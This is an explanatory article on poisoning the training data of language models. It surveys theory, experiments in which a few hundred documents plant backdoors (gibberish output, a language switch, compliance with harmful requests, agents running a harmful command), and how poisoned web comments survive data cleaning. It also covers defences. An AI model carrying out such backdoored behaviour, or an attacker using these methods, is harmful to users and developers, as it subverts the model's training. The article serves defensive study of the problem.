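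A learner can come close to this limit. Kearns and Li show that, for a finite set of rules and enough data, picking a rule with nearly the fewest disagreements with the data keeps the error below e whenever b is less than e/4. If b is below the limit by Δ, the learner needs at least on the order of e/Δ² + d/Δ examples, where d measures the complexity of the class, according to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*. Halving the gap can therefore quadruple the data required.

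An adversary who may also choose which honest examples to replace can cause about twice as much error. If 200 of the 10,000 scans show the rare growth, this adversary can reverse the labels on 100 of them, so the learner again sees 100 with each label and the error is 2 per cent instead of 1. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared what efficient algorithms can do against the two adversaries, and found that the answer depends heavily on whether the algorithm must work for every distribution of inputs or only for one fixed distribution.

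### Why a tiny share gives little comfort

Poison made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text of the largest model discussed below. The limit for a share that small is an error of about 1.6 in a million. A backdoor planted by poisoning can still work every time, because its trigger is so rare that the average error barely changes. The same is true of the backdoors that suppliers hide in finished models.

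The attacker also has an easier task than the adversary in the proof, who had to match 100 honest labels with 100 false ones. If no honest document contains the trigger, nothing in the rest of the data contradicts the poison, as with the rare mark in the freelancers' résumés. In theory a single poisoned document would be enough, but a real model doesn't reliably learn a behavior from one document among hundreds of millions, so only experiments can show how many are needed.

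For backdoors, the number of poisoned documents seems to matter more than their share of the training data. The Poison Fountain campaign hopes instead to make models worse in general. All the clean text counteracts that kind of poisoning, so *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) studies how average quality falls as the share of poison rises.

### How many documents it takes

Earlier experiments on *pretraining*, the stage at which a model learns from a huge collection of text, assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, in one case 0.1 per cent. For a model that trains on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used below. An attacker would find it hard to supply that many documents, and harder as models grow.

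In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and their training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, and ran every configuration three times.

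The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured the effect by comparing the *perplexity* (unpredictability) of the model's output with and without the trigger. An increase of more than 50 indicates noticeably degraded text. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. The attack did not succeed with 100 documents.

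| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The 250 poisoned documents contain about 420,000 tokens in every row, while the clean data grows more than twentyfold. Larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the poisoned documents' shrinking share of the data. If the pattern continues, poisoning becomes easier as models grow, because a larger training set gives an attacker more places to insert the same number of documents.

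Souly's group found the same pattern with a backdoor that switches a model from English to German. They resumed training a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the poison rate from 0.1 to 5 per cent. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. The attack needed somewhat more examples when many were in the same batch, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

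The researchers also poisoned *fine-tuning*, the later and much smaller stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. Results were similar for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the group fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. The Llama models still refused harmful requests without the trigger, even those containing something similar to the trigger, and scored about the same as clean models on standard tests.

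These results are strong evidence that the threat should not be measured as a percentage of the training data, but weaker evidence that 250 documents could seriously harm a product. Gibberish is only a nuisance, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it during pretraining. They did not put the pretrained models through realistic safety training, so they did not demonstrate a complete attack on a finished assistant.

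### Backdoors that survive the making of an agent

A second experiment tested whether an attacker could poison a model's pretraining data so that the finished agent would run a harmful command. For *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Xinyan Hu, Pingbang Hu and colleagues pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1 per cent, or 100 million tokens, were poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands. This took three further stages of training, all on clean data: imitation of good examples, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

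The researchers tested two types of trigger. One was a rare string that the attacker has to place in material the agent will read. The other was a kind of ordinary text that can appear in a user's request, so the attacker does not need to do anything after the model's release. The researchers ran the agent 32 times on each of about 1,000 test requests and counted the attack on a request as successful if the agent produced the harmful command at least once.

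| Parameters | Success with ordinary text as the trigger | Success with a rare string as the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting the best of 32 attempts makes sense for an attacker who can try many times, but it overstates how reliably the backdoor works on a single attempt. If every request were equally vulnerable, a success rate of only 7.8 per cent per attempt would produce a 92.7 per cent success rate over 32 attempts, since 1 − (1 − 0.078)³² is about 0.93. The corresponding per-attempt rate for the rare string is 0.35 per cent. Requests differ in vulnerability, so the true average rates per attempt are at least this high.

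The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests. At 4 billion parameters, for example, they averaged 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks after pretraining, against 58.3 for the clean model. The poisoned models almost never produced the harmful command without the trigger. Testing for the backdoor straight after pretraining would usually have missed it, because it rarely showed until the model had learned the format in which agents receive requests.

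The team then lowered the amount of poison for the largest model, using the rare string and a single training run at each level.

| Share of training data | Poisoned tokens | Success in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 million | 20.0% |
| 0.01% | 10 million | 0.8% |
| 0.0005% | 500,000 | 1.4% |

The first figure differs from the 10.5 per cent above because the earlier one was an average over three runs. The last two figures are in the wrong order, which the team attributes to noise. With about 1,000 requests, 1.4 per cent is only about 14 successes, but the agent never produced the command on the same tasks without the trigger.

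The lowest level used 2,500 documents, which together contained roughly as much text as Souly's 250. That amount reliably produced gibberish in a pretrained model but only a faint backdoor in a finished agent. This suggests that 250 is not a universal threshold. It does not contradict the finding that the number needed is nearly constant, because the agent had to learn a more complicated behaviour and retain it through a lot of clean training. The team did not test ordinary text as a trigger at low rates, though that type of trigger worked far better at 0.1 per cent.

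Frontier models are far larger than any of these, and nobody has published a comparable test on one. The rise in success from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters is worrying, but all three models trained on the same amount of text and poison, so the comparison cannot show whether poisoning a larger model with proportionally more clean data would take a fixed 100 million tokens, a fixed 0.1 per cent of the data, or some other amount. Developers of frontier models also often add a stage of high-quality data between pretraining and fine-tuning, and its effect on poison is unknown. Finally, the command was a fixed piece of text, so it remains unknown whether poisoning could teach an agent to write subtly flawed code that suits each project.

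### Whether poison reaches the training data

In both experiments, the researchers put the poison directly in the training set. An outside attacker has to publish it and hope that it survives collection and cleaning. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how likely poison is to survive if it is posted in the comment sections of ordinary websites. They worked with saved copies of pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and posted nothing on real sites.

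Their estimate multiplies three probabilities. They detected comments on 3.4 per cent of pages. The software that extracts text from a page kept 71.9 per cent of the inserted comments. The filters used for Dolma 3, an open training set, then kept 5.5 per cent of those. The overall chance is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13 per cent.

An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final data would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages. That would be a lot of work for a person, but automated software could do it. The filters removed most of the poison, but they also removed all but 7.2 per cent of the pages with genuine comments. They selected for general quality and did little to distinguish the attacker's text from anyone else's.

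The estimate is for one archive and one set of filters, and large developers may use very different ones. It also assumes that sites with comments on their pages would accept the attacker's comments, although many have protections that a saved page does not show. Graf and colleagues found that automated advertising, another possible route, does not work because the text of the advertisements never reaches the extracted page.

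Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. Rewriting removed the signal from poison meant to produce gibberish, but about two thirds of the poisoned claims survived. A rewriting model can easily discard nonsense, but it is supposed to preserve a page's claims, including the false ones.

### Training many models and taking a vote

A developer who cannot keep all poison out of the training data could try to limit its effect. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a defence with a mathematical guarantee. The learner divides the training data into k parts, trains a separate model on each and gives the models' most common answer. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part using only that example's content, so adding a poisoned example cannot move any other example. Adding or removing one example therefore affects only one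 part and can change at most one model's answer.

Suppose 1,000 models vote 800 to 200 that an email is safe. Each poisoned document can change at most one vote, which reduces the lead of 600 by two. The result is therefore guaranteed to stay the same with up to 300 poisoned documents, or 299 if a tie would go to the other answer. In general, the guarantee covers up to half as many poisoned documents as the gap in votes between the top two answers, so it can never exceed half the number of models. Altering an existing document counts as two changes, a removal and an addition. The guarantee assumes nothing about the content of the poison, so it covers backdoors with any trigger.

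The drawback is that each model learns from only 1/k of the data. The table gives results for 60,000 images of handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10, a harder set of 50,000 photographs of objects. The last column shows how many added or removed images the vote could withstand for at least half of the test images.

| Data | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
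| Digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |

The method works well on digits because a model can learn them from a few dozen examples. On CIFAR-10, using more models made the vote less accurate and less robust, because weak models disagree, which shrinks the winning margin.

Splitting the training data among models that vote on each answer is much less practical for language models. A guarantee against 250 poisoned documents takes at least 500 models, even if they all agree. Dividing 260 billion tokens among 500 models leaves 520 million for each. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, so the developer would replace one model of 13 billion parameters with 500 that are each 500 times smaller. Giving each model its own 260 billion tokens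 instead would take 130 trillion tokens, and every answer would require running all 500 models.

A cleverer scheme may not be able to avoid this. If the *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is correct, and the individual models learn as efficiently as possible from their data, then partitioning and voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

Guarantees are more practical when part of the data is trustworthy. If only the labels are in doubt, all the models can share what they learn from the unlabelled images. Levine and Feizi's method, adapted in this way, used 1,000 models on CIFAR-10 and reached 89.0 per cent accuracy. For at least half of the test images, it tolerated 392 false labels in the training data. Similarly, if a developer writes the candidate answers itself and buys only the judgements, only the judgements are in doubt.

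Fine-tuning datasets are also small enough to make some guarantees against poisoning practical. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends these guarantees from fixed categories to generated text, including an agent's use of tools. *Tuning without Peeking* (2025) proposes a method of training on users' preferences in which the number of preferences an attacker must control in each round grows with the square root of the number of users. With a hundred times as many users, the attacker would have to control ten times as many preferences, although the share of users needed would fall to a tenth of what it was.

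### Recording who supplied each example

The limit in Kearns and Li's theorem applies when a malicious example looks like any other. A learner can do better if it is told which examples came from the same source. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) proves that if fewer than half of the sources are malicious, the learner can get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error, given enough data from each source.

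Their method compares the sources with one another. The distance between sources i and j is the largest difference in risk that any hypothesis h has on their data:

d(i, j) = max over h of |rᵢ(h) − rⱼ(h)|.

The learner keeps a source if it is within a set distance of at least half of the other sources, then trains on all the data it kept. Honest sources are kept because, with enough data, their measured risks are nearly equal. A malicious source is kept only if it is close to at least one honest source, which limits the harm it can do.

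Suppose four honest hospitals each find that a model has an error rate of about 7 per cent, and the permitted distance is one percentage point. If a fifth hospital submits data on which the error rate is 25 per cent, the learner rejects it. Data that gives 8 per cent would pass, but would raise the average only from 7 to 7.2 per cent. With more scans from each hospital, the learner can reduce the permitted distance and leave less room for manipulation.

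Merging the data first removes this protection. If one of the five hospitals is malicious, then for any method that ignores where the scans came from, there is a case where a perfect rule exists but the method has more than a 5 per cent chance of an error above 3 per cent. This is true however many scans each hospital supplies. Konstantinov and colleagues also show that honest hospitals can learn faster together than alone when few of the others are malicious, and that the method does not require the number of malicious hospitals as an input.

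This method is hard to apply to web text for three reasons. Its guarantee requires plenty of data from each source, no matter how many sources there are, and a typical commenter supplies only a few sentences. The guarantee also requires most sources to be honest, and one person can open thousands of accounts. Finally, the method compares average risks, so a large source that hides 250 poisoned documents among millions of good ones would probably pass. I expect the method to be most useful to a developer with a handful of large data vendors, and mainly against distortions that affect average performance.

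The method also assumes that honest sources draw their data from the same distribution. Hospitals that stain tissue differently or have unusual patients violate this assumption, so the learner might reject an honest hospital. A wider permitted distance would avoid this but would also let a malicious hospital's data deviate further.

Economists have measured the value of knowing sources differently. In *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources*, Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues (2026) compare a *source-aware* learner, who knows how reliable the source of each report is, with a *source-blind* learner, who sees only the reports. Both try to determine which of two possibilities is true. If no source is misleading on average, and the average source is at least a distance ε from being useless, the source-blind learner needs at most on the order of 1/ε times as much data to do as well as the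 source-aware learner.

Suppose one reviewer in 100 knows whether a product works and the others toss a coin. A source-aware learner needs about 230 reviews to be right 95 per cent of the time, because a single informed review settles the question. A source-blind learner needs about 27,000, because only 50.5 per cent of the reviews favour the truth.

More data stops being a substitute for knowing the source once some sources lie. If half of the reviewers report the truth and the other half report the opposite, the reviews split evenly whether or not the product works, so a learner that doesn't know who wrote each review can't tell if it does. A learner that knows which reviewers lie needs only one review, since it can reverse a liar's report. Immorlica and colleagues exclude fake sources from their main theorem because the advantage of knowing the source would otherwise have no limit.

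Knowing who supplied a document is much less informative than knowing whether its author lies, but it lets a developer compare sources, investigate suspicious ones and remove everything a supplier contributed if that supplier turns out to be malicious. Developers often lose even this information. Graf and colleagues point out that data pipelines usually treat a web page as one document, so a stranger's comment on a newspaper's site counts as part of the newspaper's article.

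Suggested defenses include separating comments from the main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post anonymously, and comparing copies of a page over time to find recent additions. Dropping all comments would stop attackers from using them to poison the data, but would also remove a lot of genuine discussion. Websites could help too, by requiring users to log in or limiting how often they can post.

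### Filtering out the poison

A filter that examines the text itself can work even when the author is unknown, and it could help even if it is imperfect. Suppose a training set has 200 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned, and a filter catches 90 per cent of the poisoned documents while wrongly removing 1 per cent of the clean ones. It would discard 2 million clean documents to remove 225 poisoned ones, but developers already discard far more than that for poor quality. The remaining 25 would be well below the 100 that failed in Souly and colleagues' tests. The attacker would have to place 2,500 poisoned documents to get 250 past the filter.

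It is difficult to build a filter that catches 90 per cent of poisoned documents. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tried three detectors of unusual text on poisoned fine-tuning data, applying each to the instructions, the responses and the two together. Most of these configurations detected no poisoned examples, because the examples were fluent and relevant and looked harmless. The most effective poison in the experiments with agents also read like ordinary prose.

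Learning to recognise a particular backdoor may be more feasible. Whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that relies on cryptography no outsider can break, but a model can learn a backdoor from poisoned data only if the trigger is simple enough to learn from examples. A defender should then be able to learn the trigger from examples too. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) tested this with triggers that required up to ten different strings to appear together. Given inputs correctly labelled as triggering the backdoor or not, the defender needed about as many examples as the attacker, and both needed more as the trigger became more complicated.

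This is encouraging in principle, but a defender with thousands of correctly marked inputs would already know a lot about the backdoor. Finding the first few inputs that trigger it is the hard part in practice.

### Training on clean data afterwards

Developers train models further after pretraining, but results are mixed on whether this removes the poison. Souly and colleagues continued training the models that switched to German for at least 1,700 steps on clean text, and the backdoor slowly weakened. The backdoors had all worked almost perfectly before the clean training, but how quickly they weakened depended on how the poison had been mixed into the earlier data. One weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps, so a developer could not predict from a backdoor's early decline how long it would last.

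Graf and colleagues studied poison without a trigger, which taught models to favour one company over a competitor. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data in which up to 0.1 per cent of the tokens were poison. At that rate, pretrained models preferred the attacker's company on a larger share of test questions, with an increase of 18.6 percentage points in the smallest model and 19.0 in the largest. After fine-tuning on clean data, the increase fell to 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest.

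The agents showed the opposite pattern. At 4 billion parameters, the backdoor triggered by ordinary text succeeded 92.0 per cent of the time after the first stage of clean training, 91.3 after the second and 92.7 after the third. The backdoor triggered by the rare string succeeded 13.1, 13.8 and 10.5 per cent of the time after the same stages. Larger models were more vulnerable with both triggers.

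The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, including what they measured and how much fine-tuning they did. One plausible explanation is that clean training teaches a model how to answer ordinary questions, including requests to compare two companies, but rarely teaches it how to respond to the trigger. If so, clean training should work better against biased opinions than against backdoors. It can still remove some backdoors. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes a case in which fine-tuning on clean examples completely removed a backdoor triggered by headlines about events after the model's training. Other backdoors in the review persisted.

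A developer who can't be sure a model is clean can still restrict what it does. Hu and colleagues consider this the more practical defence for agents, because the agent eventually has to run a command, whatever the trigger is. The developer can confine the agent to an isolated environment, allow only approved commands, or require a person to confirm risky ones. These measures stop a harmful command that someone can recognise, but they would do much less against an agent that writes code with a small, deliberate flaw.
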